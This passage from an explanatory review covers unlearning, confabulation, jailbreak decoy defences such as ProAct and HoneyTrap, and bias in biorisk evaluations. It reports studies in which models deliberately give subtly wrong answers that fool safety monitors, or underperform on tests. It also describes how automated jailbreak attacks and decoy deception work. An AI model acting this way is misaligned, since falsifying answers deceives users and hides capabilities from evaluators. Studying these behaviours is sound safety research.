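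Training the model afterwards made a large difference. Teaching it to say "I don't know" worked on most questions at first, but the model dropped more than half of those refusals at the follow-up. ReVa, the researchers' own method, shifts the model's internal activity towards the pattern it shows when it declines to answer. With BLUR, the resulting refusals almost always lasted, but the model still attempted more than a third of the questions.

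A model may also decline to answer a question when it knows the answer. When the researchers trained a model to say "I don't know" without first using RMU or BLUR, it often declined the open-ended questions but still chose many of the right answers in the multiple-choice test.

Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option to a multiple-choice test can give a misleading measure of abstention. The model unlearned with RMU chose it 9% of the time. Some models that had undergone cruder unlearning chose it far more often, but they chose "I like the weather in California" almost as often when the researchers put that in its place. The preference largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the options, because these models had been choosing the last option regardless of its content.

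The unlearning method strongly affects what a model produces in place of the lost knowledge. *Confess What You Know* (2026) includes an example about a single fact concerning a fictional author. Some unlearned models still gave the fact, one invented a different detail and one expressed uncertainty. The method in *BLADE* (2026) sometimes makes the model produce meaningless strings of characters. The paper argues that this can be better than a plausible wrong answer, which may mislead people, and that a developer could easily convert the strings to "I don't know".

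Some of this work uses reasoning models, but it concerns scattered facts. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) tested ways to make such models forget fictional authors. One earlier method left the facts in both the chain of thought and the answer. Another made the chain collapse into repetition on at least 95% of the relevant questions. The paper's own system checks each sentence of the chain, cuts the chain at the first one that reveals a fact the model is meant to forget, and steers the model towards "I don't know". It produced no inventions in the paper's tests, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so the model still has the facts and hasn't learned to recognise when it lacks one.

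*CiPO* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach by having the model write a false answer to replace the true one, then coherent reasoning that leads to the false answer, and training the model on both. A reasoning model that has forgotten a fact this way invents an answer because its developers trained it to give a false one.

### How a missing subject differs from scattered missing facts

Most research on abstention concerns isolated missing facts. For example, a model may have learned about a village, its school and its teachers, but not a particular teacher's birthday. Filtering can remove most of a subject, including the facts related to the one a question needs. No experiment has directly compared the two cases in the same model, so the differences described here are inferences.

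An unfamiliar subject could make it easier for a model to abstain. The subject's names and technical terms would be new to the model, so its default refusal might stay active, as it may have done for invented titles in the HalluHard tests.

But filters seldom remove every mention of a subject. For example, a news story that used a single blocklist term in passing could stay in the biology models' training text. A model may then recognise a subject's name but know almost nothing about it, and this is when models seem most likely to guess.

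Technical terms are also often made of ordinary words. A model that had never read about beekeeping could take "bee space" to mean the room each bee needs and calculate a figure from the size of an insect. It could not tell from the phrase that the term has a special meaning, just as the medical models could not tell that a cold is an illness.

A model can also use general knowledge to build an answer. A model trained without any text on beekeeping would still know about insects, farm animals and wooden boxes. If someone asked how to stop a colony from leaving its hive, it might correctly work out that crowding is a problem and suggest more room. It could then add a temperature, a feeding schedule and a date for the work, all invented but typical of farming advice. The correct advice would make the invented details more believable.

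The model would also be less able to catch its own mistakes. If it lacks only the boiling point of undecane, a guess of 300 °C conflicts with the boiling points it knows for neighbouring compounds. If it lacks those too, it may know nothing that contradicts a wrong guess. Sampling several answers could still expose the problem, but the samples could agree on a wrong answer if they all started from the same misleading analogy.

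Models trained only on old text offer harmless examples of what happens when much of the world is missing from the training data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text published before 1931. Asked about 2026, it described steamships, railroads and penny novels, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. A question about the future invites speculation, so that answer isn't a failure to abstain. *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) provides a closer example of invention. Its model, trained on texts from 1800 to 1875, had no concept of a computer, so it built an explanation from the ideas it did have, describing the machine as a "hypertrophied lung".

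Training for reasoning could make a model more likely to abstain or more likely to invent. Thinking before answering gives the model more opportunity to notice that every term in a question is unfamiliar, but also to use general science to build a detailed case for an invented answer. Training on maths has made some models more likely to invent tools they don't have. Invention is the more likely default, because filtering removes facts without teaching a model what to do when it lacks them. Training a model specifically to decline could change that, as it did for the medical models that had seen blanks.

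Researchers could test this with existing models, because O'Brien and colleagues have released filtered and unfiltered models of the same design. Researchers could give both kinds the same training in conversation and reasoning, then ask them open-ended questions about the harmless material that the filter removed by mistake.

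## Do invented hazardous details mislead people who want to do harm?

Invented details probably slow some people down, but nobody knows how many or for how long. The closest evidence comes from volunteers who answered film trivia, worked through hard biology questions or tried to learn laboratory skills. Wrong answers misled them easily when nothing exposed the mistake. In a laboratory, where failed experiments did expose mistakes, novices using error-prone AI models did about as well as novices without them. Some researchers have built systems that give false answers on purpose. These systems fooled automated attackers, but the experiments didn't include people.

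### How soon an error shows

On one view, a model that confabulates about a dangerous subject is safer than one that abstains. A novice usually can't tell a made-up detail from a real one, and may buy the wrong materials and spend weeks on a method that can't work. After a refusal, the novice can immediately look elsewhere.

The opposite view is that people will find most invented details to be wrong once they check other sources or try the method. Filtering a model's training text doesn't remove information from libraries or the internet, so a person may be able to look the detail up. They may also try the method once, see it fail and correct it. A wrong instruction can also injure the person who follows it, or their neighbours.

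Which view is right depends on how soon and how visibly an error shows. Suppose a student wants to measure the vitamin C in orange juice. A common school method is to mix the juice with starch and add iodine solution drop by drop. The vitamin C uses up the iodine at first, and when it runs out, the next drop turns the starch blue-black. The amount of iodine added then gives the amount of vitamin C. The student asks a model that never learned this method, and the model makes up one of these details:

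| Invented detail | What the student notices | When |
|---|---|---|
| Use phenolphthalein instead of starch | The blue-black colour never appears | Within minutes |
| Each millilitre of iodine stands for 1.8 mg of vitamin C (for this solution, the true figure is 0.9 mg) | Nothing, unless the student also tests a tablet of known strength | Within an hour, or never |
| Opened juice keeps all its vitamin C for a month | Results that slowly fall, which the student may blame on the juice | After weeks |
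| Clean a cold glass jar with boiling water | The jar cracks | At once, perhaps with a scald |

The first error wastes a glass of juice. The second could end up in the student's report, with every result twice too high.

Slow feedback also makes an error harder to find. Suppose the method fails and the student suspects five details, one of which is wrong. If they look up and correct one detail at a time, retrying the method after each one, they will need three more attempts on average. That takes an hour if each attempt lasts 20 minutes, but nine weeks if each lasts three weeks. A student who looks up all five details before starting loses almost no time.

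So an invented detail protects best when attempts are slow, failures are hard to interpret and good sources are hard to find. These conditions may hold for some dangerous projects but not others.

### When nothing exposes the mistake

People readily accept wrong answers when nothing contradicts them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Each participant received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could see advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers picked details that web text seldom mentions, so the model's answers were nearly always wrong.

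In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those with AI declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments added money for half the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment the AI's answer appeared automatically, whether or not the participant wanted it. These are the percentages without AI and with it:

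| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | no | 17 → 1 | 28 → 10 |
| Third | yes | 21 → 2 | 33 → 17 |
| Fourth | no | 32 → 2 | 28 → 11 |
| Fourth | yes | 41 → 8 | 27 → 16 |
| Fifth | no | 35 → 1 | 27 → 7 |
| Fifth | yes | 39 → 7 | 27 → 14 |

Participants with AI answered more questions but got fewer right than those without it, so the advice must have led some of them to give up an answer that they knew or could have reached. They were also far more confident in the third experiment, the only one that measured confidence. With no money at stake, their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for participants without AI.

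When money was at stake in that experiment, participants with AI got 17% of the questions right and about 81% wrong, losing an average of 38 cents. Participants without AI lost about 8 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing. With a penalty of 1, the break-even point for answering is 50% confidence, and participants with AI put their confidence at about 74%. Answering was sensible given that confidence, but the confidence was badly mistaken. Language models behaved similarly when Kalai and colleagues gave them stated penalties.

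Money made people more careful. In the third experiment they asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and in all three experiments those with AI got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected AI to weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but found no sign that it did.

Someone planning a serious crime has much more to lose than 60 cents and might check answers much more carefully. The researchers didn't record whether participants looked anything up, and a film quiz has no failed attempts to make people suspicious. The quiz model was wrong nearly every time, while a real model mixes true answers with false ones. That mix could make the false answers more believable, but the experiments didn't test this.

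### When experiments fail

Laboratory work does supply that kind of feedback. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran in 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Half the participants had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks, including measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells and assembling DNA. Together the tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial is not known to cause disease.

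The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Inaccurate advice was part of the reason AI didn't help more. For the DNA task, participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and the models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and reagents (substances needed for a reaction). Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

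On that task, the models' errors seem to have cancelled out the advantage of a faster start, without leaving users worse off than people who relied on the internet. No group used an error-free model, so the trial can't show how much better people would have done without the errors.

The models were more useful in the cell-growing task, where 69% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A model that invents details about one part of a project can still help with another, and a person who fails at the end may have learned a lot.

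Only nine people completed the central tasks, so the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. Its margin of error includes both AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter and AI raising it 2.6 times. The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 19% without AI and 40% with it. They afterwards pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

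The trial also made mistakes unusually easy to recover from. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, with materials from a fully equipped laboratory, and they could send off DNA and learn within 24 hours whether it had the right sequence. Such quick feedback is closer to the missing blue-black colour than to the slowly falling vitamin C results. A person working alone might have to pay for each attempt and wait for new materials, so the same invented detail could waste far more of their time and money. They would also lack the safety training that every participant received, which makes an accident more likely.

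Feedback seems to have changed how much people trusted the models. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The film quiz measured trust before anything had gone wrong, so eight weeks of practical work is a better guide to a long project.

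### Mostly wrong, but better than the internet

Answers can be wrong more often than right and still be the best available to a novice. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* for Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. *Uplift* is how much better people do a task with a model than with the internet alone.

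The study had 57 participants with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each typically did one long computer task under one condition. All the work was on a computer, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

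Participants' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times. The paper's headline figure, 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Four of the tests also had scores from experts who had only the internet, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

At 17% accuracy, most answers were still wrong, and people often didn't realise it. Participants with AI who said they were 100% confident scored about 45% on average. Those without AI who said the same scored about 35%, so the overconfidence didn't come from AI alone. Access to the models made people more confident, but at moderate and high confidence it also made them better calibrated, probably because these models were often right. The opposite happened in the film quiz.

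If a project depended on three independent answers of this kind, each given with full confidence, all three would be right about 9% of the time with AI (0.45³) and 4% without it (0.35³). The person with AI would usually fail but would still be about twice as likely to succeed, so invented details in this case reduce the uplift from AI without eliminating it.

About 83% of participants with AI tried to verify what the models told them, and 52% expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Both figures are approximate because they come from language models' classifications of participants' written comments, and they don't measure how many of the checks worked. Checking also had a downside, since participants must have doubted some correct answers. The models alone often scored higher than the people using them, and participants who deferred more to the models tended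 to do better.

In one virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper on which the task was based. The average score was 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers suggest that the paper had already supplied what the models would otherwise have provided. If so, a person who already has a reliable document benefits less from a model's knowledge and is less likely to be misled by details it invents. However, refusals and a mistake in the participants' instructions make this task's results less certain.

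### Do misleading answers deter better than refusals?

In their discussion, Zhang and colleagues write that outright refusals are often less effective than plausible but misleading answers. They argue that a refusal is easy to recognise as a safety measure, so a determined person may look for another route. A misleading answer can make that person more confident while they waste effort on an approach that fails.

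The study's main results don't test this. It compared people who had AI with people who didn't, and the researchers didn't deliberately give any group misleading answers. Refusals were also too uncommon for a useful comparison, since about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. The study couldn't measure deterrence either, because its participants had agreed to answer a fixed set of questions. The researchers therefore couldn't see whether a refusal would have made someone give up or whether a false answer would have kept them working on it for a month.

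The statement is therefore a hypothesis. The film experiments support one part of it, because wrong answers raised people's confidence and almost stopped them from saying they didn't know. But those experiments had no refusals either, and they ended as soon as a participant typed an answer.

Higher confidence could also make matters worse. Someone with a passing interest in a dangerous project may drop it after a refusal, but begin if a model gives them what looks like a complete plan. They might fail, but they might also hurt someone or pick up practical skills, as the novices in the Active Site trial did when they got further through the tasks without finishing them. A fair test would need to count those outcomes as well as the hours wasted. Researchers could run one on a harmless project like the vitamin C measurement, giving some novices correct help, some a refusal, some an "I don't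 know" and some a false method.

### Decoys on purpose

A *decoy answer* is a deliberately false or useless answer made to look like the harmful help someone requested. The idea comes from computer security, where defenders set up fake systems, called honeypots, to attract intruders and waste their time. Unlike confabulation, a decoy doesn't depend on the model lacking a fact, and the developer can control when the model uses one.

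Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, built a system called ProAct to stop automated attacks. In these attacks, a program sends a model a forbidden request, scores the reply and rewrites the request, repeating this until it gets what it wants. Each refusal tells the program that it needs to try something else. ProAct takes that signal away in three steps:

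1. It watches the model's replies for safety refusals and does nothing if there isn't one.
2. When the model refuses, a second model reads a short summary of the request and writes a decoy that should contain nothing harmful.
3. A third model judges whether the decoy looks like real harmful help. If it doesn't, the second model tries again, up to a fixed limit.

The attacking program then scores the decoy as a success and stops.

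The researchers tested all 96 combinations of four attack programs, six models and four sets of harmful requests. In the best case, ProAct cut the share of successful attacks from 94% to zero. The average reduction ranged from 11 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, which already resisted most attacks, to 61 for a small Qwen model. The strongest attack program still succeeded 80% of the time in the combination where it did best.

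There is direct evidence that a false answer can work better than a refusal against automated attackers. But the attackers in this experiment may have been easy to fool, because the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, ran the attacks, wrote the decoys and judged whether they were convincing. In effect, the decoys had already convinced the model they were meant to fool. Stronger judges accepted slightly fewer decoys, but GPT-5 still accepted 89% in a separate test.

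The main experiments involved no human attackers, so they did not test whether the decoys would fool a person. The most common kinds of decoy included text in emoji or binary, which a language model may mistake for concealed instructions. A person who decoded the text would find nothing useful. Unlike an attack program, which only has to score the answer, someone who wants to carry out a plan also has to act on it.

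*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for handling longer conversations in which a request becomes harmful step by step. As the signs of harmful intent grow, one part of the system delays and gives vague replies, another offers advice that sounds useful but isn't, a third keeps a record of the attack and a fourth coordinates the other three. The researchers tested it on 100 attack conversations and 100 ordinary ones, which ran for 3 to 10 turns.

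Attacks against HoneyTrap succeeded 6% to 14% of the time on average across the four models tested. Its "mislead success rate" averaged between 53% and 67%, compared with 24% to 32% for the best of the four rival defences. The attackers were prepared conversations, and three language models judged how harmful the replies were, with one grade on the scale reserved for misleading replies. The rate therefore measures how often language models judged a reply misleading, not how often anyone believed it.

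The researchers' main example, in which an attacker wants a defamatory article about a president, also shows where decoys can't work. Someone who asks for an article can tell as soon as they read it that it isn't what they wanted. A decoy has a better chance when someone asks for a method whose faults appear only when it is tried, and the vitamin C example suggests that decoys work best when the faults appear late. Neither system's main metrics are broken down by how soon the faults would appear.

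Both experiments measured effects that matter more to automated attackers than to human ones. Li and colleagues found that HoneyTrap made attackers use more text over conversations of 5 to 20 turns, which raises the computing bill for an automated attack but would take a person only a few more minutes of typing. A person's larger loss would be months of work on a false method after the conversation ended, and neither experiment tracked what people did then.

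### Who else would receive the decoys

Zhao and colleagues report that ProAct doesn't affect a model's usefulness, because it acts only when the model refuses. They checked this with IFEval, which tests how well models follow ordinary instructions, such as those about format. Models have little reason to refuse those requests, so the test could hardly have detected a problem. Li and colleagues report average quality scores of 7.1 to 8.4 for HoneyTrap's replies, but they also used ordinary conversations, about writing, coding and similar subjects, rather than harmless requests that could be mistaken for harmful ones.

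People whose legitimate requests look dangerous are most at risk of being misled. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of 16 combinations of models and the software that runs them, found significant refusal rates on routine biology tasks. It attributes these refusals partly to safeguards that react more to the wording of a request than to the biology. A system that replaced each of those refusals with a decoy would give working scientists false information.

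Even an accurate detector could often send decoys to innocent people, because few requests come from people who mean harm. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 biology requests do, and a detector catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 requests. The system sends 1,089 decoys, and 92% go to people who did nothing wrong.

A scientist who gets a decoy may act on it instead of looking elsewhere, as they would know to do after a refusal. The film experiments suggest that many people would act on it. They might also pass it on to colleagues who never saw the conversation. Safety testers would receive decoys too, unless the developer told them or switched the system off.

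Decoys can also cause accidents. Whoever writes one has to make sure that it is false and safe to follow, which takes knowledge of the subject. ProAct tries to solve this by asking for meaningless content. Confabulation has no such control, because a model trained without data on a subject can't tell whether the mixture it has made up is harmless, dangerous or, by luck or derivation, correct. This is a serious weakness in any plan to rely on confabulation as a safeguard after filtering.

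The effect on trust is harder to measure. If a company announced that its models sometimes give false answers about chemistry, both criminals and chemistry teachers would have reason to doubt every answer, and that doubt might deter the criminals. If the company kept the practice secret, it would work better until someone discovered it. Users would then have reason to wonder which other subjects were affected.

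### Developers' honesty rules

Two leading developers have published rules that suggest models should not give decoys. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec its formal framework for model behaviour. In one example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model has confidential instructions never to use the word "delve", and a user asks whether the instructions mention that word. The model should reply that it can't help. Answering "No" is a violation, with the comment "The assistant should refuse rather than lie".

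The document does allow the model to answer untruthfully in this setting as a last resort, but only if that is strictly necessary to protect information explicitly marked as confidential, or if the user is clearly acting in bad faith to trick it into revealing its instructions. OpenAI notes that detailed rules about hazardous information can themselves be hazardous, so the exception could cover a lie that protects such rules. It doesn't cover inventing a false method for someone who asks for a dangerous one.

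Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is stricter about deception in general. It says the company's models should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone they interact with, and it rules out even white lies. It treats honesty as very close to an absolute rule. This is partly because a model talks to so many people that a lie which seems justified in one conversation can damage trust in all the others.

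The same document says that a model that decides not to help fully should make that clear, and should not give a weaker answer while implying that it is the best available. The model may withhold its reasons, but it should act as a "transparent conscientious objector". Anthropic also wants its models to tell users what they can't help with, so that users can seek help elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues consider this openness a weakness of refusals, because a person who means harm can also go elsewhere.

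Anthropic wants its models to decline requests that could help someone cause mass casualties, even when the person asking is probably a legitimate researcher, such as one working on vaccines. It accepts that this will deny some researchers help, but a refusal doesn't deceive them.

A developer could try to technically comply with such rules by having a separate program write the decoys, as ProAct does, so that the main model itself only refuses. The user would still receive a false answer from the company's product and could not tell which program wrote it.

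Confabulation is less clear-cut, because a model that invents an answer to fill a gap in its knowledge isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone. But Anthropic's document also calls for calibrated answers that acknowledge a lack of knowledge where it matters. A developer with the same rule might filter a dangerous subject out of the training data and find that the model makes up answers about it. If the developer left that behavior in place to waste criminals' time, it would be breaking the rule on purpose.

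## What do invented details do to risk evaluations?

Invented details can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone make a weapon, and a person or a program grades its answers. A grader that can't tell a convincing invention from a correct detail will credit the model with knowledge it lacks. Experts who catch the inventions may treat them as evidence that the model is safe, but that evidence could disappear once models get better at recognising what they don't know. Some models also give wrong answers on purpose, which can hide knowledge they have.

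### Noise and bias in grading

Grading errors are *noise* if they are as likely to raise a score as to lower it. Noise mostly cancels out over many answers. *Bias* is error that tends to shift scores in one direction, and asking more questions doesn't reduce it.

In a pass-or-fail test, a mistake about an invented answer can only raise the score, so inventions create bias. Suppose a model answers a share q of the questions correctly and makes up answers to the rest. The grader passes a correct answer with probability d and a wrong one with probability e. On average,

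observed pass rate = q·d + (1 − q)·e

To take illustrative values, say the model is right 30% of the time, and the grader passes 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones:

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.285 + 0.28 = 0.565

The model appears to pass 56.5% of the questions, nearly twice its true share. Chance would typically shift that figure by about 5 points in either direction on a test of 100 questions, and by about half a point on a test of 10,000. A larger test would therefore reduce the random variation without correcting the overestimate.

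The same grader makes progress look smaller than it is. If the next version of the model got 50% right, a gain of 20 points, its pass rate would rise by only 11 points, to 67.5%.

The score also depends on what a model does when it lacks the answer. This table applies the same grader to three models, assuming that it never passes an abstention:

| Model | Right | Made up | Abstained | Appears to pass |
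|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 30%, guesses at the rest | 30% | 70% | 0% | 56.5% |
| Knows 30%, abstains on the rest | 30% | 0% | 70% | 28.5% |
| Knows nothing, always guesses | 0% | 100% | 0% | 40% |

Two of these models have the same amount of knowledge, yet the one that guesses appears twice as capable as the one that abstains. Even the model with no knowledge outscores the one that abstains. A developer who taught a model to abstain could therefore make it appear half as dangerous without removing any knowledge.

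If experts regrade a sample of the answers, the tester can estimate d and e and work back to the true share:

q = (observed pass rate − e)/(d − e) = (0.565 − 0.4)/(0.95 − 0.4) = 0.3

The result depends on an accurate estimate of e, the share of wrong answers that the grader passes. A tester who thought the grader passed 20% of wrong answers, when it really passed 40%, would conclude that the model was right 49% of the time. It can also be hard to reuse one estimate of e across models, because a more fluent model may invent more convincing details.

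*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers report chemical and biological tests, so that outsiders can see what a test measured, how the developer ran it and how the result affected decisions. If developers published a grader's two error rates next to each pass rate, readers could correct the pass rate themselves.

### Guessing on multiple-choice questions

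Developers can avoid judging free text by asking questions with fixed answers. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

These tests have their own upward bias, because blind guesses are sometimes right. With four options, the expected score of a model that knows a share k of the answers, k + (1 − k)/4, is the grading formula with d = 1 and e = 1/4. Rearranging it gives the correction for guessing:

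k = (observed score − 0.25)/0.75

A model that can answer 30% of the questions without guessing will score about 47.5%, and the correction brings that back to 30%. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer has the same effect, because the model would lose 17.5 points for its 52.5 wrong answers per hundred questions.

The correction fails when guesses aren't blind. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio questions, so by the formula, a program that did this would know 28% of the biology. A model that can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time, and the formula counts that partial knowledge as full knowledge of some answers.

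### Counting empty answers as dangerous

A *jailbreak* is a way of getting a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Safety researchers use jailbreaks to test how reliably models refuse, and by 2024 many papers reported success rates of nearly 100%. Two studies from that year argued that many of the answers counted as successes were useless to anyone who wanted to do harm.

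Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, blamed the grading, because many researchers had counted any reply that wasn't an explicit refusal as a success. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate against GPT-4, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

They then had five people rate how far 1,361 replies, from four models, gave the forbidden help. They compared the median human rating with the scores of nine automated graders, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Five of the graders are shown here:

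| Grader | Average bias | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 rating the harm | +0.21 | 0.26 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| HarmBench, a trained classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 |
| StrongREJECT, the researchers' own | +0.01 | 0.08 |

The search for refusal phrases made large errors, nearly all of which overstated the danger. OpenAI's tool mostly erred by understating it. HarmBench and StrongREJECT also misjudged individual replies, but their errors almost cancelled out, as random errors would.

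Bias can also distort comparisons between jailbreaks. The researchers ranked 17 jailbreaks by how useful people found the replies, and the ranking from the phrase search correlated with that ranking at −0.39. Jailbreaks that ranked higher in the phrase search therefore tended to produce less useful replies.

StrongREJECT has a language model judge whether a reply is a refusal, how specific it is and how convincing it is:

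score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2

Gibberish and empty boasting score low on this formula, but confabulations are often specific and convincing. If someone asked how much vitamin C each millilitre of the iodine solution corresponded to, the answer "1.8 mg" could get full marks, although the true figure is half that.

The human raters may also have missed plausible wrong numbers. The researchers spent $2,500 on labelling, or about 37 cents for each person's rating of a reply, which wouldn't pay for much fact-checking. StrongREJECT's low bias therefore shows that it agrees with people reading quickly, but not that either the people or the program could spot such errors.

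Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* that a reply can break a developer's rules without being useful for causing harm, and that many jailbreaks counted as successes are hallucinations. Their grading system tests for factual errors directly. It checks first whether the model complied, then whether the reply is coherent and relevant, and finally whether it would work. For example, it runs code in a sealed environment and compares scientific claims with reference answers written by experts.

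Where no expert has written a reference answer, the system uses an uncensored language model to check each step against its own knowledge. Mei and colleagues chose this kind of model because ordinary ones often refuse to look at such material, but they acknowledge that it makes mistakes. A harder problem to fix is that a checker trained on much the same text as the model it checks may share that model's gaps and misconceptions, and will then pass the errors that are hardest to spot.

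### What jailbreaks cost in accuracy

The quality of a dangerous answer is hard to judge without expert knowledge, and it is also hard to know how well the model would have answered without the jailbreak. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers.

They first had to make models refuse such questions. In some experiments they instructed the model not to discuss a subject such as mathematics, and in others they trained it to refuse. They also reworded school maths problems to sound dangerous, for instance by asking the model to add up bombs. To make sure the rewording hadn't made the problems harder, they wrote matching versions about things like unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

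The researchers then applied eight jailbreaks to the models and compared the answers with the models' normal performance:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak)/normal accuracy

Accuracy under the jailbreak covers only questions that the model attempted, so remaining refusals don't count as errors. The largest relative drop in accuracy was 92%, on mathematics. With a drop that large, a model that normally got 90% of the problems right would get about 7% right. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, although they prevented refusals about as well.

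Some jailbreaks barely lowered accuracy, which shows that the models could still do the maths. A jailbreak that lowered it a lot must have damaged the answers in some other way, so its errors don't come from a knowledge gap.

Invented details can lead testers to overestimate or underestimate risk. If testers count every reply that isn't a refusal, they would record a jailbreak that makes the model less accurate as a success, even if nearly every answer was wrong. Testers who check the answers but try only that jailbreak might conclude that the model lacks the ability, when someone using a different method could get correct help from it.

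Multiple-choice tests understate how much ability a model loses to a jailbreak, because the model can still guess some answers correctly. Nikolić and colleagues also used 1,000 four-option questions from WMDP-Bio's question bank. If a model normally gets 60% of such questions right, a jailbreak that reduces it to blind guessing still leaves it with 25%, so the jailbreak tax is 58%. On maths problems with open answers, the same loss would produce a tax of nearly 100%.

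Souly and colleagues had also found that jailbreaks tend to reduce a model's abilities. Nikolić and colleagues note that an earlier study of AI agents found little loss, but that study used only one jailbreak. The loss of accuracy seems to depend heavily on the jailbreak method, so a result from one jailbreak is weak evidence about another.

### Wrong answers on purpose

All of these errors happen because a model can't produce the right answer, at least under test conditions. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (ICLR 2026) describes models that respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but are subtly wrong or useless in practice. The models do this even when they have other options, such as refusing.

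The result resembles a decoy answer, except that no developer designed it. The researchers found no apparent cause for the behaviour. It varied unpredictably, even between models of the same family, though more capable models were better at it.

These answers fooled every output-based monitor the researchers tested. Such answers have a high e in the grading formula, and the model appears to have given in to a jailbreak even though it has provided nothing useful. The researchers conclude that this makes benchmark scores unreliable.

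But a deliberately wrong answer can also conceal what a model knows. Suppose a model knows the right answers to 80% of a set of questions, falsifies half of those, and makes up answers to the other 20%. Only 40% of its answers are right. The grader from the earlier example would pass

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.62

So the automated score is 62% and an expert's would be 40%, while the model has the knowledge to answer 80% correctly. Expert grading moves the estimate further from what the model is capable of, whereas with ordinary confabulation it moves the estimate closer. The expert is right that the falsified answers are useless, but a jailbreak or extra training that stopped the falsifying could double the share of correct answers.

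Testers therefore need to know why an answer is wrong. The researchers trained linear probes on the models' internal activity and report that the probes reliably detect the dishonesty. They checked the probes on questions with verifiable answers. They also pushed the model's activity in the directions the probes had found to test whether those directions affect its behaviour.

A probe like this might separate deliberate falsehood from confabulation, because a model that never learned a figure has no true figure to hide. If an answer is wrong and the probe detects no dishonesty, a knowledge gap is the more likely explanation. But outside testers can use the method only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals, and many see only its text.

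Developers also test *helpful-only* models, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests and so should be less likely to hold back. Even so, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small share of harmful or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic believes this didn't significantly affect its conclusions.

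### Counting errors that would ruin a project

The most direct way to find out whether errors matter is to have experts check a complete plan for mistakes that would make it fail. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes such a trial. Biologists with PhDs but no background in biological weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a full laboratory protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Some had only the internet, and others also had a helpful-only Claude model.

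The grading rubric was worth 96 points and included 18 *critical failures*, errors that would each make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic said it would consider a model's ability notable if the people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, or 10% of the 18.

| Group | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
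| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
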